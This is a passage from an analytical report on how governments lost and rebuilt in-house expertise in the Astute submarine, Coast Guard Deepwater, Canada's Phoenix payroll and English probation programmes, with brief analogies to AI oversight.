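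Testing suffered in the same way. The ministry and the navy had previously been responsible for it, but the Astute contract gave the job to the prime contractor, and planning began only about five years after the contract was signed. Barrow had not tested any nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first boat of a new class for almost 17. In September 2007, soon after the launch of the first boat, an oil pump failed and two turbine generators ran metal on metal. Workers at the Devonport dockyard in Plymouth, who refitted submarines already in service, still had relevant experience, but they worked for a different company, and neither the ministry nor BAE involved them in the testing.

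### Help from Electric Boat

In 2003 the ministry asked for Electric Boat's help through an agreement with the US government. About 100 of the company's designers and managers took part, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They helped adapt the design software and began producing the detailed drawings the yard needed.

They also taught Barrow newer ways of building. The yard had kept pipes to two metres or less so that a worker could carry them down into a submarine, which meant a great many welds. Electric Boat showed the yard how to stand hull sections on end and fit much of the equipment before joining them. Electric Boat also helped write a single plan for design and construction, and one of its employees eventually became BAE's project director for Astute. But Barrow's craftsmen were used to working from sparse drawings and their own judgement,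 and the detailed new drawings at first caused confusion and delay.

Electric Boat had these skills because it had never stopped building submarines. The United States also cut its plans after the Cold War, but it still built three of the 29 Seawolf-class submarines it had intended, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and soon moved on to the Virginia class. Britain was able to borrow skills that the United States had paid to keep in use, but this required a willing ally among the few countries that can build nuclear submarines.

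### Taking back control

The ministry and BAE agreed the outline of a new contract in February 2003 and signed the contract on 17 December, according to Hansard. It removed the price ceiling and limited BAE's liability. The ministry added about £430 million, and BAE accepted about £250 million of the overrun. The design team had to move to Barrow, where the ministry increased its own staff to more than 30. The ministry also cut the 13,000 technical requirements to about 3,000.

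The maximum price had given the ministry little protection, because it still needed the submarines and Barrow was the only yard building them. But BAE lost heavily too, which suggests that it was not simply exploiting the ministry's weak bargaining position. The National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 2003* (2004) put the combined overruns on Astute and the Nimrod patrol aircraft at £1,541 million for the ministry and £1,050 million for BAE. In 2007 the price of Astute rose by another £580 million, partly because of inflation.

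Design authority took the longest to recover. Under the arrangements RAND describes, the ministry would take over design authority for the first three boats once they were in service, and would hold it during construction for the other four. The third boat was still under construction in 2011.

| Step | Date | Years after the 1997 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the delay becomes clear | August 2002 | 5 |
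| Electric Boat begins to help | 2003 | 6 |
| Ministry and BAE sign the new contract | December 2003 | Nearly 7 |
| First boat launched | June 2007 | 10 |
| First boat joins the navy | August 2010 | 13 |
| Ministry becomes design authority for the third boat | 2011 or later | At least 14 |

### How much of the damage came from the gap

A ministry design team that had gone almost 20 years without designing a submarine would have lost skill as well. The US Virginia class shows that a break in building does harm even when the customer is knowledgeable. Electric Boat shared the work with a yard at Newport News, Virginia, which had not built a submarine for ten years. The US Navy had kept its own experts, and Electric Boat gave the other yard a lot of help, but the U.S. Naval Institute still reports a significant difference between the two yards' performance on the first few boats.

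The Virginia programme nevertheless succeeded, and Newport News could rely on a partner that had stayed in practice. On Astute, the gap probably explains much of the slow construction and the loss of suppliers. Contracting out better explains why a firm with no submarine experience was in charge of the design, why its designers worked so far from the yard, and why the ministry took five years to discover how serious the problems were. The effects of the two are hard to separate completely, because contracting out also lengthened the gap. More than three years passed between the first draft invitation to bid and the signing of the contract.

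Some of the delay may also have come from ordinary optimism about military projects. In 2003 the National Audit Office found that seven older projects, including Astute, were a combined 333 months late, an average of almost four years each. Most of the seven did not involve submarines.

### The programme in 2026

By 2005 the ministry was asking RAND what expertise it needed in-house to manage submarine programmes. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005), part of RAND's reply, advised the ministry to keep a core of designers in work when demand was low.

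After the government postponed the replacement of its missile submarines in 2010, the ministry slowed Astute to avoid another gap and keep people in practice. DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy faces shortage of attack submarines* reports the National Audit Office's estimate that this added £200 million in costs and delayed each boat by an average of two years and four months. Some of Astute's later delays were therefore deliberate, though the audit office also linked the decision to the ministry's need to balance its budget in the short term.

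In April 2018 the ministry set up a separate organisation for submarines, the Submarine Delivery Agency. Design work has since shown signs of recovery. A preliminary review of SSN-AUKUS, the attack submarine that Britain is developing with Australia and the United States, finished on 1 July 2026, three months early (Langford, 2026, *New nuclear sub design review finished ahead of schedule*). Production is due to start in 2027. Finishing the review early is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the ministry can judge BAE's design.

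Construction has recovered less. The sixth Astute boat, Agamemnon, began sea trials only in September 2026 (Allison, 2026, *Powerful new British nuclear attack submarine starts trials*). Barrow was then still building the seventh, Achilles, alongside four new missile submarines. According to Scott, in *UK submarine production faces uphill climb*, a fire in the assembly hall in October 2024 left the delivery date of Achilles uncertain, and the total cost of the class is more than £12 billion, up from the £9 billion the ministry expected in 2011.

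Philip Mathias, a retired rear admiral who once directed the ministry's nuclear policy, told The Telegraph that Britain could no longer manage a nuclear submarine programme. Nuclear Engineering International quotes him blaming a failure to plan for replacing key people. He also said that Agamemnon had taken more than 13 years to build, longer than any previous submarine for the navy. Mathias wants Britain to leave the AUKUS project. The early design review counts against his claim that every part of the programme is getting worse, but the building record supports his concern about delays. The government wants a new SSN-AUKUS boat every 18 months. Lord Case, who chairs a body called Team Barrow, told MPs this was "a very demanding target".

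## The US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, where contractors oversaw themselves

Britain's Ministry of Defence cut its supervision of the shipyard building the Astute submarines to four people. The US Coast Guard went further in June 2002 and paid the contractor on its Deepwater programme to do much of the supervising. Deepwater was meant to replace or modernise more than 90 ships and 200 aircraft that work mostly more than 50 miles from shore. It was the largest purchase in the Coast Guard's history, expected to cost $17 billion over 30 years.

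The contractor, Integrated Coast Guard Systems (ICGS), was a joint venture of the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It served as a "lead systems integrator", a firm that decides what equipment a government needs, buys it and makes it work together. The Coast Guard described the results it wanted, such as being able to intercept people entering the country illegally by sea, and ICGS chose the ships and aircraft and wrote their specifications. ICGS also held technical authority over every design, according to *Coast Guard* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Coast Guard officials said that ICGS priced its proposal as a package and that the Coast Guard could not reject any single part of it.

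### Who judged the integrator

ICGS passed more than 98 per cent of its money to its two parent companies. According to GAO's *Contract Management* (2004), the parents and their subsidiaries kept over 40 per cent of the money for their own work, and the parents alone decided whether to make a piece of equipment themselves or invite other firms to compete. A Coast Guard official told GAO that the agency had hired an integrator because it lacked the expertise to make such decisions itself.

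The Coast Guard oversaw the programme mainly through more than 30 joint teams of its own staff and the contractors' employees. The programme needed 264 government staff but had 209. Often fewer than half of a team's members came to its meetings. After the first year the Coast Guard gave ICGS a score of 87 per cent and a bonus of $4.0 million out of a possible $4.6 million. The score left out the comments of the specialist who monitored the design and delivery of ships, and he didn't know this until GAO spoke to him.

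The Coast Guard also changed its benchmark for Deepwater's costs. It had planned to compare the programme's lifetime cost with an estimate of what it would have paid to replace its ships and aircraft in the traditional way. Instead it used ICGS's own projection of about $71 billion, plus 10 per cent. ICGS could meet that benchmark by staying within 10 per cent of its own forecast, even if traditional purchasing would have been cheaper.

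Less than two years into the contract, officials thought changing integrators was unrealistic, because ICGS had chosen all the equipment and a new firm would need a new plan. The Coast Guard had lost bargaining power well before its own staff had time to forget their skills.

### Thirteen extra feet

One of the first projects was to lengthen the Coast Guard's 49 patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The added length at the stern made room for a ramp to launch a small boat, and each vessel also received a new superstructure and new electronics. According to MarineLink, the conversions were meant to raise each boat's maximum use from 2,200 to 2,500 hours a year until a new class was ready. Bollinger, the shipyard that had built the boats, did the conversions as a subcontractor.

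Engineers saw a risk before the work began, according to their testimony in *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Contract* (2007), the record of an April hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Scott Sampson, who in 2002 worked for a US Navy unit specialising in small craft, told the Coast Guard and later Bollinger that the longer hull might be too weak. His unit had worked on a similar extension of a Navy boat. Debu Ghosh, who headed the Coast Guard's boat engineering branch, was also concerned, partly because shipyards normally lengthen a light vessel in the middle. He asked for $42,000 to have the Navy unit help review the design, but the Deepwater office would not pay. Ghosh attributed the refusal to the type of contract, which made the contractor solely responsible for the design's success.

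A hull bends like a beam as it passes over waves. The stress in its plating is roughly

*σ* = *M* / *Z*,

where *M* is the bending moment, or how strongly the waves bend the hull, and *Z* is the section modulus, a measure of how well the hull's cross-section resists bending. Bollinger calculated that *Z* was about twice what the standard required. After the first boat failed, the Coast Guard discovered that the calculation was wrong and that *Z* fell short of the standard. Bollinger had therefore overstated it by a factor of about two or more, and the real stress was higher than expected by the same factor.

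The mistake also led the designers to skip a check for buckling. Thin plates can buckle under compression at a much lower stress than it takes to stretch steel permanently. On these boats, the plates could buckle at about 7,200 pounds per square inch, while permanently stretching the steel took about 40,000. Ghosh testified that nobody did the buckling calculation, because the hull appeared so strong and the industry rules of the time did not require it for so short a boat.

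Bollinger delivered the first converted boat, the Matagorda, in March 2004. That September its deck and side buckled in seas reported to be only four to six feet high. ICGS proposed welding straps along the sides, which raised the section modulus, a measure of the hull's resistance to bending, to the standard, but the boats continued to deform. In November 2006 mechanics changing an engine on another boat, the Attu, found more buckling, according to Soundings. The Coast Guard's chief engineer then inspected five others and found similar damage on all five. On 30 November the Coast Guard withdrew all eight converted boats from service.

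In April 2007 the Coast Guard's commandant, Admiral Thad Allen, decided to retire the converted boats permanently. Repairs would have cost more than $50 million, and engineers had found no single root cause, according to Military Times' *Coast Guard to decommission troubled 123s* (2013). GAO estimates that the conversions cost $95 million, while the Office of Inspector General (2009) at Homeland Security, the Coast Guard's parent department, puts the figure at $87 million. GAO reported in 2008 that the Coast Guard also lost patrol hours, especially around Florida. The Coast Guard tried to recover money from the contractors, and Bollinger eventually settled a claim over the work, according to gCaptain's *Bollinger Shipyard settles case claiming it bungled Coast Guard hull lengthenings*.

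The $42,000 review might not have saved the boats. Ghosh told the committee that the Navy would have recommended a higher section modulus, which the Coast Guard later tried without success. But an independent reviewer could have found the calculation error before Bollinger cut into the first hull. Ghosh also agreed that it would have been more prudent to convert one boat and test it at sea before converting the others.

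### Certificates that nobody checked

Bollinger apparently did not know that its calculation was wrong, so it could not have warned the Coast Guard. The boats' electronics are clearer evidence of the danger of letting a contractor certify its own work. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) found that 30 components on the outside of the boats did not meet the contract's weather requirements, although the contractor had certified that they did. On the Matagorda's form, the contractor stated that no weather requirement applied, even though the same form cited the military standard that set the limits. The report treats these faults as unrelated to the hull problems.

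The Coast Guard said it learned of the problem in July 2005, after accepting seven of the eight boats. The inspector general pointed out that anyone who had reviewed the contractor's paperwork would have noticed it. Few people were available to review it. Cathy Martindale, the official who accepted the Matagorda, was the only contracting officer for four types of vessel and relied on technical colleagues to tell her whether the work complied. She told the House committee that the job needed five contracting officers, each with two or three specialists.

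Much of the information came from inside the contractor. Michael DeKort, who led Lockheed Martin's engineering work on the boats' electronics, spent two and a half years trying to get his employer to fix the faults before he complained to the inspector general in February 2006. He testified that Lockheed Martin had also fitted a small boat with radios that were not weatherproof, and that it agreed to replace them only because it rained on the day of a test. Senior managers told him his allegations were baseless.

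The inspector general confirmed two of DeKort's four allegations, about weatherproofing and about cables that could give off toxic smoke in a fire. The other two concerned equipment that met the contract. The security cameras had blind spots, for example, but the contract required a video surveillance system without specifying what it had to cover. Hart and colleagues' model of incomplete contracts predicts this kind of result. DeKort had also warned that poorly shielded cables might leak secret information, but tests on two boats found no leaks from them.

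Joe Michel, the Coast Guard's lead engineer for the boats' electronics, had independently reached many of the same conclusions as DeKort. He raised them as high as he could within the programme, but some of the problems were still unresolved when he moved to another job. Unlike Railtrack, which had too few people who could understand what its contractors were doing, the Coast Guard had Michel and Ghosh, who saw problems early. But it had given the contractor the authority to decide what to do about them. Deepwater is therefore weak evidence that contracting out erodes expertise. It is stronger evidence that experts cannot protect an organisation that has also delegated the checking, which is relevant to using AI systems to check other AI systems.

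### The case for hiring an integrator

The Coast Guard had successfully bought patrol boats before, but it had never run a programme of this size. Its ships were ageing, and recruiting enough qualified people would have taken years. ICGS beat two other teams for the contract. GAO had called the approach risky in 2001, but in February 2003 one of its officials told a Senate subcommittee that the Coast Guard's planning was "among the best of the federal agencies we have evaluated", according to Route Fifty's *Coast Guard's Deepwater is afloat, GAO says* (2003).

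Some of the work went well. Robert Braden, another Lockheed Martin engineer, testified that in 2003 his team upgraded communications at a shore station and on an older ship within a month, and that more successful installations followed. He was describing his own work, but the committee heard no comparable complaints about it.

These arguments justify hiring outside help, but they are a weaker defence of letting the contractor judge its own work. The Navy had offered to review the hull for a fee, and the Coast Guard could have bought such independent advice without first building a large staff. It could also have ordered one class of ship at a time, although making all the equipment work together would then have been harder.

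DeKort did not think the structure was the root problem. He argued that there was enough oversight and information for competent, honest managers to correct the faults, and that no contract could prevent every failure. He may be right about these faults, but a customer that relies on its contractor's honesty has little protection when managers have reason to put the schedule and budget first.

### Taking the role back

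On 17 April 2007 Allen announced that the Coast Guard would become its own systems integrator, and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on contractors to do the government's work. The next day Rear Admiral Gary Blore, who ran Deepwater, told the House committee that the Coast Guard could not yet take over the whole role. He had added about 45 staff positions in a year, but could not always fill his 22 contracting officer positions. The Navy supplied a quarter of his project staff at the Pascagoula shipyard in Mississippi, and the Coast Guard paid for their time.

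| Task | Who did it under the 2002 contract | Who took it over after April 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the mix of ships and aircraft | ICGS | Coast Guard |
| Technical authority over designs | ICGS | Designated Coast Guard directorates |
| Choosing suppliers | Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman | Coast Guard, increasingly through open competition |
| Checking that work met standards | Contractors certified much of their own work | Coast Guard, with more help from the Navy and the American Bureau of Shipping |
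| Estimating costs | ICGS | Coast Guard, one type of equipment at a time |

The American Bureau of Shipping is an independent body that sets standards for ships and inspects them during construction. It had no expertise in military electronics, so the Coast Guard continued to rely on a Navy command to test secure communications and certified the results itself.

The Coast Guard was able to use the same shipyard again. In September 2008 it awarded Bollinger a contract for a new class of patrol boat, the Fast Response Cutter, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2012). This time it chose a modified version of an existing commercial boat, so its engineers could learn from a working vessel.

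### Better estimates and empty posts

By 2009 the Coast Guard understood better what it was buying, which made the programme look more expensive. The official cost of $24.2 billion, set in 2007, reflected what ICGS expected its contracts to cost. The Coast Guard's own estimates for some of the ships and aircraft were as much as $2.7 billion higher, or about 39 per cent more for that equipment. GAO attributes changes in cost and schedule partly to the Coast Guard's better knowledge of the programme. Network Rail likewise replaced Railtrack's forecasts with higher ones of its own. A rise in estimated costs soon after a public body takes work back is therefore poor evidence that the change has made the work more expensive.

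The Coast Guard took back the authority to make decisions much faster than it could hire people to exercise it. In April 2009, two years after Allen's announcement, 16 per cent of positions in its acquisition branch were vacant, including jobs for contracting officers and systems engineers. The Coast Guard requested money for 100 more positions and meanwhile used more support contractors, private staff who help officials manage purchases. It had also missed its own deadline of March 2009 for applying its full purchasing procedures to every Deepwater project, and had recently ordered some equipment without finishing the documents that set out what the equipment had to do and how to test it.

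Congress banned private lead systems integrators for the Coast Guard in 2010, with some exceptions, and rewrote the ban in 2012. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on use of lead systems integrators* forbids the commandant from using a private firm in that role and requires open competition for contracts unless general purchasing law allows an exception. The ban was still in force in April 2026. The Coast Guard had decided to abandon the arrangement three years before the 2010 ban, so the ban did not cause the reversal, but it stops a later commandant who is short of staff from hiring another integrator.

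## Canada's Phoenix payroll, where staff left before the software worked

Unlike the US Coast Guard, which had trouble hiring experts it had never employed, Canada's government already had people who knew how to pay its staff. It abolished their jobs because it expected new software called Phoenix to do much of the work. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, although Phoenix was conventional software, not AI. Phoenix went live in 2016 and soon paid tens of thousands of people wrongly. Ten years later the government was still working through the backlog and preparing to replace the system.

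### The staffing plan

In 2009 the federal government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) describes two projects, both run by the department Public Services and Procurement Canada. In one, the department moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. In the other, it hired IBM in June 2011 to adapt PeopleSoft, a commercial software package, to the government's needs. Together the projects had a budget of $310 million (all amounts are in Canadian dollars), and the government expected them to save about $70 million a year from 2016–17.

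Most of the saving depended on employing fewer pay advisers, who process changes such as a promotion or parental leave, answer employees' questions and correct errors. They had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules, which came from over 105 collective agreements with unions and from other contracts, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). By early 2016 the department had abolished about 1,200 adviser positions in the 46 organisations and created 460 in Miramichi, along with 90 support jobs. The other 55 organisations kept their roughly 800 advisers.

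Before the change, each adviser handled 184 employees' files on average. The department expected each to handle 200 after the move to Miramichi, New Brunswick, and 400 once Phoenix was running. At 400 files each, 460 advisers could cover the 184,000 employees concerned with no slack. But many experienced advisers did not move there. By July 2015 the department knew that the Miramichi staff, many of them new to the job, could handle only about 150 files each on the old software. At that rate it needed more than 1,200 advisers, roughly the number of positions it was abolishing. It hired no more, and then doubled the centre's load by sending it the remaining 92,000 files.

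The government lost many of the people who understood the pay advisers' work when it moved that work to another town, even though the work stayed in the public sector. Some might have left anyway. Arianne Reza, who heads Public Services and Procurement Canada, told MPs that turnover among advisers was already high in the early 2000s, according to the department's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

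### Cutting the software to fit the budget

In spring 2012 IBM told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and introduce. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves spending, had allowed $155 million. The three executives in charge of Phoenix did not ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, decided not to test some others, assigned fewer people to the project and shortened the gap between its two launch dates from seven months to two.

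One of the postponed functions was retroactive pay, which covers changes that have already taken effect. Phoenix was designed on the assumption that departments would enter changes as they happened, but they often entered them later. In early 2017, the paperwork for new employees arrived an average of 8 to 10 days after they had started work. About a quarter of the outstanding requests that year concerned acting pay, the extra money for filling in for a superior. An experienced adviser could have told the designers that late requests were routine, but the department did not use other departments' experience of complex pay when it decided what Phoenix had to do.

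The department had listed 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. Auditors later examined 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested the system as a whole. It had planned a pilot in one department, but the executives cancelled it in June 2015 because the software had major defects and a later pilot would have delayed the launch. A pilot could have shown the executives how serious the defects were while the old system was still paying everyone.

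Almost nobody could overrule the three Phoenix executives. The deputy minister, the civil servant who headed the department, received information about the project only from them. The department planned four internal audits and did none. An outside firm, S.i. Systems, concluded that Phoenix was ready, but the executives had approved both its questions and its list of interviewees, all of whom worked on the project. Deepwater's contractors had similarly certified much of their own work. In Canada, public officials controlled the checks, so keeping that job inside government did not make it independent.

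### Why the government could not go back

In January 2016, 14 other departments and agencies told the department that they had significant concerns, including poor training, failed tests and Miramichi's inability to process requests on time. On 29 January, the department's representatives assured a meeting of more than 30 senior officials that it had dealt with these problems or had procedures to do so. They also warned that a delay would be risky, partly because there was too little money and too few pay advisers to keep the old system running. The government had cut advisers because it expected Phoenix to replace them, and the representatives were now giving the shortage as a reason to launch Phoenix. Money was short partly because the executives had chosen not to ask the Treasury Board for more.

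On 11 February the consultants Gartner, working for the Treasury Board's staff, advised the government to start with a few departments that had simple pay needs and to keep the old system running in parallel. This would have let the department compare the two systems' results and fall back on the old one if Phoenix failed. The executives did not consider the advice before the first 34 departments and agencies switched to Phoenix on 24 February. The other 67 followed in April.

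The department finished a contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problem. The plan did not explain how they would fix it, and nobody had tested the plan.

Once everyone had moved to Phoenix and the government had retired the old system, going back would have meant restoring 40-year-old software, transferring pay records back to it, and finding people to run it. The old system left many steps to advisers, so it depended on their knowledge of the pay rules. Restoring the software would not have brought that knowledge back, and the staff in Miramichi had already fallen behind on the old system when they had only half the files. Statistics Canada did keep its existing pay system for temporary census workers in 2016, but they were only a small part of the payroll.

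### Errors, backlog and cost

The number of outstanding requests in the 46 organisations that relied on Miramichi had begun to rise before Phoenix arrived.

| Date | Stage | Employees with an outstanding request | Outstanding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Miramichi finishes hiring | 15,480 | 41,774 |
| January 2016 | Last month before the launch | 35,912 | 95,589 |
| April 2016 | All departments now on Phoenix | 72,182 | 206,223 |
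| June 2017 | 16 months after the launch | 152,517 | 494,534 |

In the 2017 audit's sample of employees from across the government, about 30 per cent had an error in their pay in April 2016, and 51 per cent did a year later. By June 2017 the government owed $228 million to 51,000 people it had underpaid, and 59,000 people it had overpaid owed it $295 million.

The department took four months to recognise that the problem was serious and about another year to understand it better. It did not track pay errors, and at first thought many arose because staff and managers did not understand how and when to enter information. It began analysing Phoenix's 200 or so custom programs only in March 2017, and had examined six by the end of June. Advisers often did not know why Phoenix had rejected an entry. The 46 organisations could no longer enter data in the pay system themselves, and often could not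 check payments before they went out. This supports the prediction that oversight weakens after expertise is lost, although a new and badly documented system would have confused experienced staff too.

In 2017 the government expected to spend $540 million over three years on the pay problems. By June 2025 the cost had reached $5.1 billion, according to Duggan (2025), *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*. That is about 73 times the annual savings the government had hoped for. The government spent $937.5 million in 2024–25 alone, including $57 million for regular pay work, according to its *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)*. PSAC's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement from a public service union, objects to a Treasury Board recommendation to stop publishing the cost, which could make it harder to track.

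### Rebuilding the pay workforce

By mid-2017 the government had hired, reassigned or planned to add close to 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the 1,200 adviser positions it had cut. It partly undid the centralisation by opening new pay offices around the country with 315 advisers and training 72 more inside departments that had lost theirs. The backlog still grew. New advisers needed training on a system that even experienced advisers could not predict.

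Outstanding transactions peaked in January 2018. The department reorganised its advisers into "pay pods", teams that each served particular departments. By November 2020 it had made more than 2,500 fixes and improvements to the software, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix* (2020).

In March 2025 the pay centre had over 1,800 staff processing transactions for 260,000 employees, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*. That is about 144 employees per staff member, compared with 184 before centralisation and the 400 planned. The comparison is rough, because the centre now also has old cases to clear and may count its staff differently. But it suggests that, nine years after its launch, Phoenix had still not made payroll processing more efficient than it was under the old system.

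The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted more than 233,000 overdue transactions in September 2025, affecting over 133,000 employees. Two-thirds of the transactions were more than a year old. The department had promised to clear all transactions that old by March 2026, but 92,000 remained late that month. It had 206,000 transactions of all ages waiting, 65 per cent fewer than at the 2018 peak.

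The department says pay was 98.4 per cent accurate at the end of 2025, while auditors found that 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay during 2024–25. These figures can be reconciled, because if 1.6 per cent of payments went wrong at random every two weeks, about a third of employees would have at least one error in a year.

### The replacement and the use of AI

In May 2025 the government confirmed that it would replace Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial system. The preliminary estimate is more than $4.2 billion, excluding the cost of moving each department to Dayforce. The first three organisations should switch in 2027–28. Phoenix will keep running until everyone has moved, so this time the government will have at least a poor fallback.

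Auditors concluded in 2026 that the government was managing the project well enough for Dayforce to deliver accurate pay and value for money, but they also found some familiar risks. The consultants Goss Gilroy, who reviewed Phoenix, had advised simplifying the pay rules before changing systems, but talks with unions have made little progress and the department is paying for custom additions to handle the old rules. In January 2026, the department shortened the schedule by three years, to March 2031, partly to limit the cost of running two systems. That leaves less time for testing and clearing the backlog, and auditors warned that old errors could pass into Dayforce. Days after their report, Alex Benay, the official leading the change, said he was leaving, according to *Key figure in Phoenix public service pay transition says he's leaving the team* (Lord, 2026).

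The department has also turned to AI. In early tests, 30 advisers using an AI assistant processed over 4,300 old transactions, 105.9 The Region (2025) reported. In June 2025 Benay said advisers had spent a year training a virtual agent called Ava, which would handle 160,000 cases over 15 months, according to The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava' to help clear Phoenix pay system backlog*. This time the department was using its advisers' knowledge to build the automation.

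By 31 December 2025, nine months into the 15-month period, the department had completed only 9 per cent of its target to build automation for those 160,000 cases, according to the Government of Canada's progress page for its human resources and pay strategy. It had meanwhile completed 72 per cent of a separate plan to close 102,600 cases more than a year old. People still handled most transactions while the backlog fell. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's monthly totals, automation handled about 27 per cent of transactions in the three months to mid-June 2025 and about 21 per cent in the three months to late March 2026. These figures do not isolate AI, which may also have helped advisers with cases counted as manual.

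### Denmark's debt-collection system

Denmark's tax authority, SKAT, also cut staff in expectation of savings from software that wasn't ready. It had taken over the collection of public debts from local governments in 2005 and planned to automate much of the work with a single system, EFI, which ran years late and started in 2013. In September 2015 the government shut EFI down after its legal advisers found that the system had collected debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to collect. SKAT then had to do much of the work by hand with a smaller staff, and unpaid debts grew while it built a replacement.

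Political economist Rosie Collington argues in *Disrupting the Welfare State?* (2022) that Danish governments' digitalisation programmes reduced the public sector's capacity and increased its dependence on private technology companies. EFI fits that argument only partly, because the unlawful collections came from faults in the system and its data, and a larger staff would not have made them legal. The staff cuts probably did more harm after the shutdown, when SKAT needed people who could collect debts without EFI.

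### Bad management or lost expertise

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". *Ten years after Phoenix*, by the public service professionals' union PIPSC, argues that Phoenix failed because the government cut its internal expertise before the system was ready. The union has an interest in defending public service jobs, but there is evidence for both views.

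Pay errors rose across all departments, including the 55 organisations that had kept their own advisers, so Phoenix would have caused serious trouble even if no adviser had left. In 2010, a health department with 78,000 employees in the Australian state of Queensland also launched a faulty payroll system. It needed more than 1,000 staff and contractors and over $1.2 billion to recover, and the auditors do not blame earlier staff cuts. But in Canada, outstanding requests more than doubled in the year before the launch, while everyone was still on the old software. Some of that rise came from moving more files to Miramichi, but auditors also found that advisers there handled fewer files each than their predecessors, largely because they lacked training and experience.

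The two causes made each other worse. Every function the executives removed from Phoenix created manual work when the government had the fewest people able to do it. A lack of staff does not explain why the repair has taken ten years, since the centre has long had more people than the government cut. Complicated pay rules and late or incorrect information from departments have outlasted the shortage.

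IBM seems to have played a smaller part in the failure. Its $274 million estimate was a warning that the department's budget was unrealistic, and the audits do not accuse the company of exploiting its position, although the department later paid it and several other firms to help diagnose the problems. Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that contractors exploit governments that depend on them. It is much better evidence about when to cut the staff a new system is meant to replace. Keeping the old positions until Phoenix was shown to work would have cost the government roughly the $70 million a year it hoped to save.

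## Probation in England and Wales, contracted out in 2014 and taken back in 2021

Probation in England and Wales is a harder test than rail maintenance of whether taking work back is enough. When Network Rail took track maintenance back, the skilled workers came with it and the track improved within a few years. Staff also transferred when the government took probation back from private companies in June 2021, but most of the available measures of the service then got worse.

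### What probation officers do

The Probation Service supervises people serving sentences in the community and people who have left prison. Before sentencing, a court may ask it for a report on why someone offended and how dangerous they are. After sentencing, a member of staff assesses the person's needs and risk of causing serious harm, writes a plan, and normally sees the person at least once a month, according to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025). Staff also refer people to drug treatment, housing help or unpaid work, and can start the process of returning them to prison or court if they break the rules.

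Much of this work calls for judgement. When someone misses an appointment, for example, staff have to work out whether the bus was late or the person has relapsed. Only qualified probation officers, who train for up to 27 months, may supervise people at high risk of causing serious harm. Less qualified colleagues, called probation service officers, take low-risk and some medium-risk cases.

### Splitting the work by risk

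Before 2014, 35 probation trusts ran probation services separately from the Ministry of Justice, according to Civil Service World's *Union calls for probation to be taken out of civil service control*. The government abolished the trusts in a reform called Transforming Rehabilitation. A new public body, the National Probation Service, took the high-risk cases. The other cases went to 21 community rehabilitation companies, which eight providers ran under contracts worth £3.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016).

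The ministry was a poorly informed customer from the start. The audit office found that it did not understand how the trusts worked before it scrapped them, according to the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. Clinks' *MPs latest criticise Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019) reports that MPs criticised the ministry for inadequate pilots and for rushing to sign the contracts before the 2015 election.

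The companies earned most of their money from the volume of work they did, with different rates for different services. They could earn more if fewer people reoffended. The ministry expected reoffending to fall by 3.7 percentage points, for which it would pay about £259 million, or 7 per cent of the contracts' value.

Payment by results works only if the contractor has substantial control over the result. Reoffending also depends on poverty, housing and how active the police are, and the audit office says it is not possible to isolate the effect of probation. A company could therefore lose money or earn a bonus regardless of how well it supervised people. MPs later concluded that payment by results did not suit probation.

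### What happened under the contracts

The companies soon earned less than expected. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into changes to Community Rehabilitation Company contracts* found that the volume of work they were paid for was well below the forecast, even though the number of people under supervision had risen. In September 2018 they also had only 59 per cent of the caseload, compared with the 64 per cent the ministry had assumed, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2019). The companies had forecast a combined profit of £269 million when they bid, but by March 2018 they were heading for a loss of £294 million.

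The ministry raised its payments in 2017 to stabilise failing services, and in July 2018 announced that it would end the contracts 14 months early. The audit office put the extra cost at £467 million, with £296 million in additional payments and at least £171 million for early termination. The ministry could hardly let supervision stop, which must have weakened its position in negotiations. But the companies were also losing money, so there is little sign that they exploited that weakness.

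Only six of the 21 companies achieved statistically significant reductions in the proportion of people reoffending in every group that the National Audit Office examined. The audit office also found that the contracts made it harder for the ministry to hold companies to account for poor services, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

Inspectors found weak supervision in many cases during the contract years. In 2018–19 they judged that staff had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 60 per cent of cases across the companies and the public service combined. On average, 46 per cent of cases received enough support from services such as drug treatment and housing. Both figures later fell to 28 per cent.

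### One public service again

In May 2019 the government decided to move the supervision of all offenders into the public service, according to *Early message to new justice secretary* (2019). HM Inspectorate of Probation's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) dates the merger to 26 June 2021. More than 7,000 staff from the companies joined about 11,000 already in the public service. HM Prison and Probation Service, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, gained formal control of all supervision on that one day.

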